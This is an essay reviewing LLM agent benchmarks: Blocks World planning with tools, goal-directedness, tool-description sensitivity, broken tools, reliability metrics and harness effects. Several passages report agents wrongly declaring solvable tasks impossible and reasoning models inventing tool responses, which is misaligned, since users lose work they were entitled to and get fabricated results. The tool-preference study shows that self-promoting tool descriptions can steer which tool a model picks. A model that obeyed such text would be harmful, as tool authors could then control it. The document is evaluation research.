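An agent with tools can look at the blocks, test an idea and move one block at a time, which it can't do in PlanBench. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind for research on industrial automation. The agent uses the Model Context Protocol to control a simulated gripper that moves the blocks. With help from a tool that checks plans, OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 38 of the 50 scenarios. Ten of the 50 had no solution, and in those o3 only had to recognise that they were unsolvable.

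### Seven tools for one gripper

| Group | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | `get_rules` | Returns the rules of the current scenario in plain English |
| Information | `get_status` | Returns the position of the blocks and what the gripper holds |
| Verification | `verify_plan` | Tests whether each action in a plan would be legal, without moving anything |
| Execution | `pick_up`, `put_down`, `stack`, `unstack` | Move one block |

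The specification of each execution tool states its conditions and effects along with its arguments. For `stack`, they are:

- **Arguments:** `block_x`, the block to place, and `block_y`, the block to place it on.
- **Preconditions:** the gripper holds `block_x`, and nothing lies on `block_y`.
- **Effects:** `block_x` is on `block_y`, and the gripper is free.

If the agent calls `stack` when a condition doesn't hold, the simulation rejects the action and returns an explanation, and the agent can then try something else. Some scenarios also forbid putting a larger block on a smaller one. All scenarios use the same seven tools, so the agent learns of this rule from `get_rules`.

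Suppose block B is on block A, and block C stands alone. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The agent proposes to unstack B from A, pick up A and stack it on C. `verify_plan` rejects the second action because the gripper is still holding B. The agent inserts "put down B" before that action and adds two actions at the end, to pick up B and stack it on A. The revised plan passes.

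The system prompt lays down this way of working in seven steps:

1. Get the rules.
2. Get the current state.
3. Write a plan.
4. Verify it.
5. Correct any faulty steps and verify again.
6. Execute the verified plan, one action at a time.
7. Confirm that the blocks have reached the goal.

Like ProcLLM's task networks, this is a written procedure, but it covers only how to use the tools, not how to solve the puzzle. The harness doesn't enforce the order of the steps. The simulation also has a tool that executes a whole plan in one call, but hsu-aut's *Blocksworld Simulation MCP Server*, the documentation on the research group's code page, lists it as disabled by default to encourage models to act step by step.

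### Fifty scenarios in five categories

The table in this simulation has room for only three to six stacks, so an agent can't always spread the blocks out first. The scenarios have 3 to 20 blocks, and their solutions take roughly 4 to 80 steps.

Jobs and colleagues sort them partly by whether every move can be "constructive", meaning that it puts a block where the block can stay. In the example above, B has to go onto the table before A can move, but this action is non-constructive because B has to move again later.

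| Category | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Every move can be constructive |
| 2. Non-constructive actions | Some blocks have to move out of the way first |
| 3. Impossible | No plan reaches the goal under the scenario's rules |
| 4. Additional constraints | No block may rest on a smaller one |
| 5. Partial observability | The agent sees the names of only the top two blocks in each stack |

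A small change can move a puzzle from one category to another. If the table in the example had room for only two stacks, B could only go onto C, where it would block A, and the puzzle would be impossible. The fourth category includes versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the block sizes determine almost every move.

### What o3 solved

Each category has ten scenarios, and o3 ran once on each. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals to the published averages. An attempt is one round of planning before a plan passes verification.

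| Category | Success | 95% interval | Attempts | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | 80% | 49–94% | 1.1 | 76 s | $0.08 |
| 2. Non-constructive actions | 70% | 40–89% | 1.7 | 290 s | $0.30 |
| 3. Impossible | 100% | 72–100% | 1.8 | 125 s | $0.08 |
| 4. Additional constraints | 70% | 40–89% | 2.2 | 732 s | $0.50 |
| 5. Partial observability | 60% | 31–83% | 3.1 | 676 s | $0.63 |

Jobs and colleagues conclude that performance declines as the scenarios become more complex. The success rates alone can't support that, because the first and fifth categories differ by only two scenarios, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 60% of the time if both were equally hard. The time and tokens o3 used are better evidence. Compared with the first category, it took nearly ten times as long in the fourth and used more than five times as many tokens in the fifth. Overall,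 o3 succeeded in 28 of the 40 solvable scenarios, or 70% (interval 55% to 82%).

o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models can solve much larger puzzles without any tools, as Corrêa and colleagues showed. The benchmark's own leaderboard, in hsu-aut's *Blocksworld Simulation*, has columns for two other approaches, but both are empty.

### The work that the plan checker does

A model writing a plan unaided has to choose moves that lead to the goal, keep track of where every block is, and notice when an action is illegal. `verify_plan` handles the third task and much of the second, because it returns the first illegal action and the reason it is illegal. The agent can then correct that action and resubmit the plan. A score from this benchmark therefore reflects the performance of o3 and the checker together, and isn't comparable with a PlanBench score. This is an inference from the design,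 since Jobs and colleagues did not run o3 without the tool.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocks World problems from planning competitions, with three minutes for each. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and a program checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model had to write a new one from scratch without being told the error. It solved 65 problems (63.7%). The median number of attempts on those was two, so the first plan was valid for at most 32 of the 102 problems. Checking and retrying therefore at least doubled the success rate.

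In the other version, the model moved one block at a time through tools, saw the position after each action, and could start again. It solved 68 problems (66.7%) and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Its lead of three problems could easily be luck, since each problem was run only once. Seeing every intermediate position evidently added little to the gains from checking and retrying. Göbel and colleagues suggest this is because the response to a legal action doesn't show whether the action brought the model closer to the goal.

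The same gap exists in `verify_plan`. As Jobs and colleagues describe it, the tool checks that a plan can be executed, but not that it reaches the goal. In the example with A, B and C, the plan "unstack B from A, stack B on C" would pass, although it puts B where A needs to go. The model has to detect this mistake itself, when it writes the plan in step 3 and when it looks at the result in step 7.

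This may explain some failures in the easiest category, where two of o3's ten runs failed. The model needed only 1.1 attempts on average, so its first plan nearly always passed, and the leaderboard shows no tool errors during execution. If the average covers every run, illegal moves didn't cause the failures. The model could have made a legal plan for the wrong arrangement, or it could have stopped too early, a failure that Jobs and colleagues observed.

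The seven steps suit the fifth category least. An agent can't write a complete plan for blocks whose names it can't see, so it has to move some of them to find out what is underneath. This was the only category in which o3 called execution tools wrongly, by giving incorrect block names. On the leaderboard, its runs in this category took an average of 0.90 times the optimal number of steps. A successful run can't be shorter than the true optimum, so either the average includes runs that ended early, or some of the stored solutions, which the researchers describe as the shortest known, are not the shortest possible.

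A factory would be sensible to include a checker whatever the model, but the checker has to be a reliable program. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action before it took effect. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen. Illegal actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. The share of runs that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected proposal used up a call.

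### Calling a puzzle impossible

The benchmark's design implies that an agent that called every scenario impossible would score 100% in the third category and 20% overall, much as an agent that does nothing passes τ-bench's refusal tasks. It would also need few steps, because it would not move any blocks.

o3 was not such an agent, because it solved 28 of the 40 solvable scenarios. But Jobs and colleagues report that it occasionally called a solvable problem unsolvable, and they don't give a number. Without that number, the 100% doesn't show how far anyone should trust the verdict. Suppose o3 had wrongly given up on 4 of the 40 solvable scenarios. It would then have called 14 scenarios impossible in all, and 4 of those verdicts (29%) would have been wrong. If all 12 of its failures had been of this kind, more than half of the verdicts would have been wrong.

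Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same mistake in the experiment by Göbel and colleagues. When it worked step by step, it declared six problems unsolvable and stopped. The version that wrote whole plans found a valid plan for four of those six.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues count failures to recognise unsolvable tasks separately from solvable tasks wrongly called impossible. They tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on 50 tasks in five domains, one of which was Blocks World. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), but they called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 runs. OpenAI's o1-preview had also missed most unsolvable block problems, so o3's ten out of ten probably reflects a real improvement, though it seems to have come with some wrongful refusals.

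### Tools that agents don't use

In their benchmark, Jobs and colleagues use the prompt to tell the agent when to look at the blocks and when to check its plan. Agents with less explicit instructions often do neither. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their agents tools for inspecting the state, advised using the tools when unsure, and warned that an illegal action would end the run, but only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh look at the state.

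Every model in that study did worse with tools than when it just wrote a plan. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan and 40% with tools. The tools can't have made the tasks harder, because an agent could have retrieved the full description with four calls, written the same plan and carried it out.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to measure that difference in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their version of Blocks World has three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. An agent can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm, and averaging four readings halves it.

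| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower of two blocks | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing divisions, calculating heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same, plus building given towers |
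| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All of the above |

When the agent has to plan and build, the environment also replaces one action in five with a random one and adds an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to one response in five.

The researchers first test each ability by itself and record the model's errors. They then simulate how well an agent with exactly those errors would do on the larger task if it used its abilities fully. For the two-block tower, the simulation takes the true heights, adds errors drawn from the model's own height estimates, picks the two blocks that seem highest, and records the true height of that tower. The measure compares this with the model's actual result and with random choices:

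$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average result. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make 17 cm. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm given its measuring errors, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

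Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, using 30 random set-ups for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, particularly those that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. Four of the readings lay between 9.65 and 11.32 cm, too close together to rank confidently. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't, and it built poor towers.

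Taking fewer measurements isn't always a fault. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, saw that two were probably the highest, measured those two three more times each, and built the best possible tower. The metric allows for this because it depends on the height of the towers, not the number of readings.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but did no better than other models when they also had to decide which towers to build. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash made a correct plan but didn't follow it. The plan was to leave block a by itself and put b and c together. The environment then changed the model's first action, so that it picked up b instead of a. The model put b down, picked up a, and stacked it on c. All ten of its actions were legal, so a tool that checks only legality would have approved them, but the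 lower tower was 5.1 cm high instead of 8.9 cm.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues give the scores in charts; *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, puts these two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It describes the measure as mostly saturated, meaning that better models have little room to score higher. The shortfalls are still notable for puzzles with at most five blocks, but these tasks couldn't show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

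Conversation length, which can reduce models' accuracy, was not the main cause of the shortfalls, except in some cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

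The measure can't establish motivation, although the word "goal-directedness" suggests it. A model that can do each part of a task is treated as fully able to do the whole task, so any difficulty in combining the parts counts as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint that a first guess might not be the best. Training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, which would make them less likely to take a tenth measurement whatever the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because limited ability can look like a lack of purpose. They also examined a model's internal activations as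 it crossed a grid, and could decode a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal.

The selection of models and runs limits the results further. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them, and runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Excluding unfinished runs probably makes the weaker models look better than they are, since an agent that never finishes isn't fully using its abilities. The method also works only for tasks that can be divided into parts whose results predict the result of the whole. Stacking blocks can be divided this way, but an airline customer who changes her mind halfway through a booking would be much harder to simulate.

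## Changing the tool descriptions and the prompt

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when it was told to "really go for it", even though the blocks and tools stayed the same. Other researchers have varied such details deliberately, keeping the model and tasks fixed while changing the wording of a tool specification, the number of tools, how a tool behaves or how the request is phrased.

### One tool described in two ways

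A model knows a tool only through its specification. Here are two specifications for a flight search that works identically in both cases:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `search_flights` | `search_flights` |
| Description | Finds flights between two cities on a date | Fast, modern travel search for any route and day |
| Arguments | `origin`, `destination`, `date` | `day`, `from_city`, `to_city` |
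| Example | None | `search_flights(origin="Lisbon", …)` |

A model can still call the tool correctly if it reads version B carefully. But the example is out of date, and a model that copies it will send an `origin` argument, which no longer exists. A developer can easily forget to update the example when renaming the arguments.

Several of the experiments use tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues created it to test whether models can turn requests into valid function calls, and describe it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). The fourth version also tests sensitivity to format, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark. The leaderboard lists that result separately and doesn't count it towards the total score.

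### Choosing between identical tools

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 258 BFCL tasks that each needed one function, and gave the model two copies of that function with the same behavior and arguments. When the copies also had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first one listed on 80.2% of tasks and the second on 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never used the second copy correctly.

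The researchers then edited one copy's description and ran every comparison in both orders to cancel out the preference for whichever tool was listed first. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited copy and the original.

| Edit to one description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective function and asks the model to call it whenever possible | 78.3% v. 10.5% | 66.9% v. 8.5% |
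| Claims to be actively maintained | 79.7% v. 18.6% | 47.7% v. 27.1% |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3% v. 41.9% | 46.7% v. 29.3% |
| Longer | 49.4% v. 37.4% | 38.2% v. 38.0% |
| Shorter | 48.4% v. 47.7% | 36.2% v. 39.0% |

One added sentence thus led to a tool being used more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. Reasoning did not prevent this. In a larger comparison, the reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the copy with the boldest claim on 87.2% of tasks and the plain copy on none.

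These edits hardly changed the models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly on 78.7% to 80.4% of tasks in the five comparisons above, and on 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. A benchmark that offers one suitable tool per job would therefore not show the edits' effect on which tool a model chooses. But if an airline's agent could choose between two booking services, the one with the more boastful description would get most of the business.

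### Renamed arguments, extra tools and shorter documentation

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests changes that developers make after an agent is in use. Its main model was Qwen3.5-9B, and 300 of its tasks came from DICE-BENCH, a set of conversations from which the model has to extract a function call.

| Change | Before | After |
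|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with outdated examples or marketing language | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed and reordered arguments | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with an overlapping description | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The "before" scores come from the same tasks with the same specifications, yet they differ by up to a point. The effects of rewording and renaming are about that size, so they could easily be noise. Adding the extra tool made the model fail about 14 more tasks out of 300.

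The comparison is slightly unfair because each task originally had only one tool, so adding another made the model choose between tools, which renaming an argument did not. But the model seldom made a well-formed call to the wrong tool. Of the 22 tasks it solved before the combined changes and failed afterwards, 20 failed because the call was invalid or incomplete, often with no tool name at all. The other two calls were valid but contained wrong values.

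A program can catch most such errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used one to compare each call with the specification and return any errors to the model for correction, and the score with all the changes rose from 71.7% to 81.3%. In a separate test, running the same prompt again raised it only to 72.7%.

On 200 BFCL tasks with heavier changes, including three extra tools, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 tasks that it had previously solved, while GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) reports that sensitivity to naming conventions and distracting functions had already been one reason for the special training behind Hammer, a family of function-calling models for personal devices. It also summarises *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), which found that performance can change when users phrase requests differently or when related tools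 are added to the toolkit.

The researchers invented the changes used in the DICE-BENCH and BFCL experiments, but the changes resemble real ones. Of the 11 entries they checked in Notion's and Stripe's changelogs, six matched the edits to documentation or arguments, and three resembled the addition of a tool.

There is less evidence on shortened documentation. The 2024 method EASYTOOL used a language model to condense long tool documentation into short, uniform instructions, and its developers reported better results with fewer tokens. The experiment by Faghih and colleagues instead measured whether a model prefers a tool with a shorter description when it could use either.

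Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this more directly by putting a compact card at the start of the prompt that listed the tool's name, description, required arguments and their types. The score on the altered BFCL tasks was 81.0% with the card and 64.0% without it. They treat this result as an upper bound because the software in these runs had access to the benchmark's record of the correct tool. The card was also added to the altered specification rather than replacing it, so the gain may come more from clarity than from brevity.

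### Tools that break or mislead

In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed what the tools do. The benchmark has 327 online retail tasks and 1,665 tools, but no block puzzles, despite its name. The agent can see only the tools it finds by searching. Even the shortest solutions need five to nine different tool calls, because each result supplies information for the next call.

To disrupt a task, the harness replaces some of the tools that could lead to the answer. It always leaves at least one complete route. If the agent needs `get_refund_status`, for example, it may find one of these instead:

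| Kind of replacement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fails openly | The tool returns an error such as "endpoint unavailable" |
| Fails silently | The tool returns a useless value, such as a refund status of "tuna" |
| Only looks suitable | The agent finds `get_order_status`, which works but answers a different question |

Without disruption, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%. GPT-5.4's score fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. The 11.4% reflects the length of the route as well as the broken tools.

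The comparison between kinds of failure is cleaner, because the researchers blocked the same tools each time and varied only how the replacements behaved. All four models in this test did worst when tools failed silently. Agents were also more likely to use the bad values from these tools in later calls. The environment rejected 12.0% of calls for this reason, compared with 9.7% when tools failed openly and 9.9% when they only looked suitable. A false but plausible refund status would probably do more harm than an error like "Tuna", which is easy to spot.

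Telling agents to keep exploring helped little. The researchers did this up to five times per task, when an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, but most models gained less than five points. In failed runs on disrupted tasks, agents had already seen at least one tool that would have advanced the task when they made 71.1% of their unproductive calls.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found that a tool's output affects success more than its specification does. They tested seven models on 15,456 cases, separately changing the user's request and the tool's interface, output and running conditions. Changes to the output lowered success the most. Some of the changed outputs had missing or conflicting information, and working out the correct result from these is harder than reading a renamed field.

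### Gains from changing only the environment

The same dependence can also help the agent. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) improved the environment without changing the model, its prompting method or the tasks. They studied 142 failed runs on five benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline and shop sections. To find where each run first went wrong, they divided the tasks into subtasks, an idea from the same planning literature as ProcLLM's task networks.

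Many of the errors were in simple operations, such as comparing or averaging numbers. The model consistently got such operations right when the researchers gave it only the numbers it needed. They attribute the errors to the rest of the prompt, which was crowded with instructions and earlier tool results.

Their changes gave the existing tools more to do:

- A product search also returns the products sorted by price.
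- The airline's reservation lookup states whether the policy allows changes to the booking.
- The tool for changing a reservation rejects changes that break the policy.
- A tool that agents usually call before another one runs both and returns the two results together.

Average success across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 rose by 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the benchmark, with a gain of 10.3 points on the airline tasks. The researchers designed the changes after studying 30 tasks from each benchmark, then tested them on 20 others. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks they had studied and 7.0 on the new ones. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the changes would help on unfamiliar tasks. The cost of running the models fell by 7% to 18%, mainly because the agents needed fewer turns.

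The gains did not always come from reducing the failures that the changes targeted. Of the 30 airline tasks the team had studied, GPT-4.1 failed 12 before the changes and nine afterwards. Errors in processing tool output fell from five to two, but violations of the airline's rules stayed at three. Two failures to follow the customer's instructions also appeared, probably because the runs now got far enough for such mistakes to matter.

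In τ-bench, the agent has to make some policy checks itself. Song and colleagues moved some of these checks into the tools, as a sensible airline would. But a score from the improved environment is weaker evidence of whether the model can follow a written policy, much as a travel-planning score obtained with a solver is weaker evidence of whether the model can plan.

### Fifteen models under four conditions

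Rabanser and colleagues, who found that faulty answer keys made agents look overconfident, built that measure as part of a broader study of reliability. The study was first released in February 2026 and now covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic launched between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on τ-bench's cleaned airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

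| Condition | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing; each task ran five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it |
| Reworded requests | GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments |
| Altered formats | Names of arguments and fields, date and time formats, and the layout of responses |
| Injected faults | Timeouts, server errors and other faults, with a 20% chance on each call |

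The altered format presents the same information differently. For example, `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`, a departure at 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the whole record moves inside a new field called `data`.

For each of the last three conditions, the researchers calculate a robustness ratio:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under the changed condition}}{\text{accuracy under the original condition}},\; 1\right)$$

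They measure the consistency of outcomes separately. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs on a task, it scores $(2p-1)^2$ for that task, and they average these scores over all tasks. With five runs per task, the agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all of them or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency (of outcomes, actions and costs), robustness, and predictability, which depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but serious failure.

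Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, but overall reliability improved much less. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Even the best models often solved a task in one run and failed it in another, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents' confidence came to match their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail.

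Reliability scores rose slowly partly because most models were already close to the maximum for faults and altered formats. Accuracy and reliability also use different scales, so a steeper line for accuracy does not by itself prove that reliability is falling behind. The low consistency is stronger evidence of that, because consistency has plenty of room to improve and anyone who ran the same task twice would notice the problem.

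The fault test is also milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the printed code, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. Nine out of ten of these faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, which are easy to detect. An agent could handle them well and still do badly in PlanBench-XL, where the replaced tools never recover and some give no sign that they are broken.

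Models differed more in how they handled rewording. Most of the leading models handled it well on the airline tasks, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools give an agent few ways to act on a misunderstanding, whereas an agent searching the web can start in the wrong direction and keep going.

### High ratios and low accuracy

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports 51.6% accuracy for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on the uncorrected airline tasks. The model's robustness scores were 1.000 for both faults and altered formats, and 0.844 for reworded requests.

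A score of 1.000 means that the agent did at least as well with faults or new formats as without them, so here it solved at least 51.6% of the tasks. The 0.844 means that the agent kept 84.4% of its original accuracy, so it solved about 43.6% of the tasks after rewording (0.844 × 51.6%). If both percentages come from five runs of each of the 50 tasks, random variation between runs would produce an eight-point gap no more than about 7% of the time.

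The robustness ratio divides by the original accuracy, so a weak agent can get a perfect score. The agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks under every condition, so all three of its ratios would be 1.000. The researchers separated reliability from capability on purpose, but the ratios should be read alongside the accuracy.

### Measurement error or a weakness in the agent

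An eight-point drop after rewording can be read as a fault in the measurement. A benchmark usually has one wording per task, though its designers could have chosen many others. If an equally good wording would have given GPT-5.2 a score of 43.6%, neither that score nor the original is precise enough to rank it against a model a few points away. Averaging over several wordings would give a better estimate, just as averaging over several runs does.

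Some of the changes in score are clearly due to scoring errors. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B's score on DICE-BENCH rose from 74.0% to 77.7% after Chattopadhyay and colleagues altered the tools. But 15 of the 23 apparent improvements appeared only because the scoring program had rejected harmless formatting differences on the original tasks.

Rewording can also change the task. One original request in the study by Rabanser and colleagues is for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names both France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. In another example, a customer's three checked bags become three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. That example comes from a conversational style of rewording that was not used in the main results.

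However, errors in the benchmark do not fully explain the sensitivity. If they caused most of it, robustness should have risen once the faulty airline tasks were removed, but it did not reliably improve.

The drop in score can also be read as a warning to users, because real customers make typos, leave out words and write in fragments. If an agent understands tidy requests but not hurried ones, its score on the tidy version overstates how well it will work for these customers. The same applies when a company adds a tool that resembles an existing one. The preference for tools with boastful descriptions is harder still to dismiss as measurement error, because it appears even when the agent's answers are correct.

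The direction of the score changes can help distinguish random error from a real weakness. Random error should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, while a real weakness should mostly lower them. The robustness ratio counts every improvement as 1, so it loses part of this evidence. Publishing the accuracy under each condition would preserve it. Someone also has to check that each rewording still has the same correct outcome and that the scoring program accepts it.

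A company writes or chooses its agent's tool specifications, so it can test them, remove outdated examples and reject invalid calls before the agent goes into service. It can't rewrite its customers' messages in advance, so for those the average score over realistic wordings is more useful than the leaderboard score, even if it is lower.

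## Changing the harness, the simulated user and the model host

τ-bench comes with four harnesses, and a tester picks one with a single setting. The tool-calling harness uses the model provider's own format for function calls. In the "act" harness the model writes each action as text, and in "react" it writes out its reasoning before each action. The few-shot harness puts worked examples into the prompt. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in all four harnesses on the same 15 shop tasks, once per task. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

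| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's success rate was 66.7% with tool-calling and 40.0% with react. It tied for first with the act harness and came last with react, so the ranking of the models depends on the harness.

Some of the difference between harnesses is luck. Zhang and colleagues repeated one of the twelve combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. Since a score can change by two on a rerun, GPT-4o's drop of four from tool-calling to react is weak evidence. GPT-4o failed six tasks in react that it had solved with tool-calling, but it also solved two that it had failed, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. The agreement among the models is more persuasive.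 React came last for all three, and if the four harnesses were equally good, the same one would come last for all three about one time in 16.

A malformed tool call ends the run in the tool-calling harness, while react tolerates it. If a model requests several calls at once, the tool-calling harness silently runs only the first. Readers can't learn about either rule from the score alone.

### When the harness does the work

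The same researchers had found a more extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated service that sometimes returns errors, duplicates and summary rows. It must then remove the duplicates and summary rows and submit the clean records with a short report on its work. Agents based on Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

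The harness retried failed requests, went through all the pages, removed the unwanted rows and submitted the result, while the model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run. The scoring program was also faulty. It checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones. Its "correctness" score depended on whether the number of rows matched the number stated in the agent's own report. A set of invented records with a tidy report scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the true records, and an empty file scored 0.648.

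Zhang and colleagues then changed the harness and the scorer, separately and together, and ran seven models on a task with duplicate records. The new harness left every decision to the model. The new scorer computed F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the agent submitted. The table gives the range of the models' average scores.

| | Original scorer | Scorer that checks the records |
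|---|---|---|
| Harness makes the decisions | 0.987 for every model | 1.000 for every model |
| Model makes the decisions | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Correcting only the scorer left all seven models tied, because the original harness had submitted byte-identical data for each of them. Changing only the harness separated the models, but the original scorer graded them inaccurately. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted perfect data and received 0.768 and 0.781, while Llama-3.3-70B received 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. The scores reflected what the models had done only when both changes were made.

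GPT-4o averaged 0.400 in the repaired version, and a larger set of 30 runs on the same task shows why. Every run began with a request for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs the model eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same request four to nine times, then submitted an empty file. The service's error message recommended trying again, using the same flag as for temporary faults. GPT-4o should have stopped repeating a request that kept failing, but a clearer error message might have saved many of those runs.

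Handing everything to the model also adds a difficulty, because the agent has to retype all the clean records in a single tool call, a job that a sensible harness would do. Llama-3.3-70B could fetch about 83% of the rows when the harness did the retyping, but on its own it submitted nothing usable. The researchers left out a task with 750 records because no model could have written them all within its output limit. The repaired benchmark therefore measures both the model's decisions and its ability to copy records, and a score of zero may reflect a failure in either.

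### Seven ready-made harnesses

Few companies would use a harness that makes a model retype a database. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses that people do use, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and way of managing the context, and all received the same files and request for each task. The benchmark has 300 office and software tasks, 26 of which involve images or other non-text material. Ten models ran in every harness on the remaining 274 general tasks.

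A program scores the files and records left at the end. Each task has three to seven parts with fixed weights, and the score is the total weight of the parts that pass every check. The score drops to zero if the agent discloses sensitive data, tampers with protected files or takes a prohibited action. "Full credit" means every part passed. The table shows average scores on the general tasks for six of the ten models.

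| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw, 73.1 | Nanobot, 66.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Code, 69.5 | Nanobot, 64.5 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode, 70.3 | Nanobot, 61.8 | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | OpenCode, 69.5 | Claude Code, 60.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Hermes, 59.6 | Nanobot, 52.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode, 65.1 | Goose, 25.9 | 39.2 |

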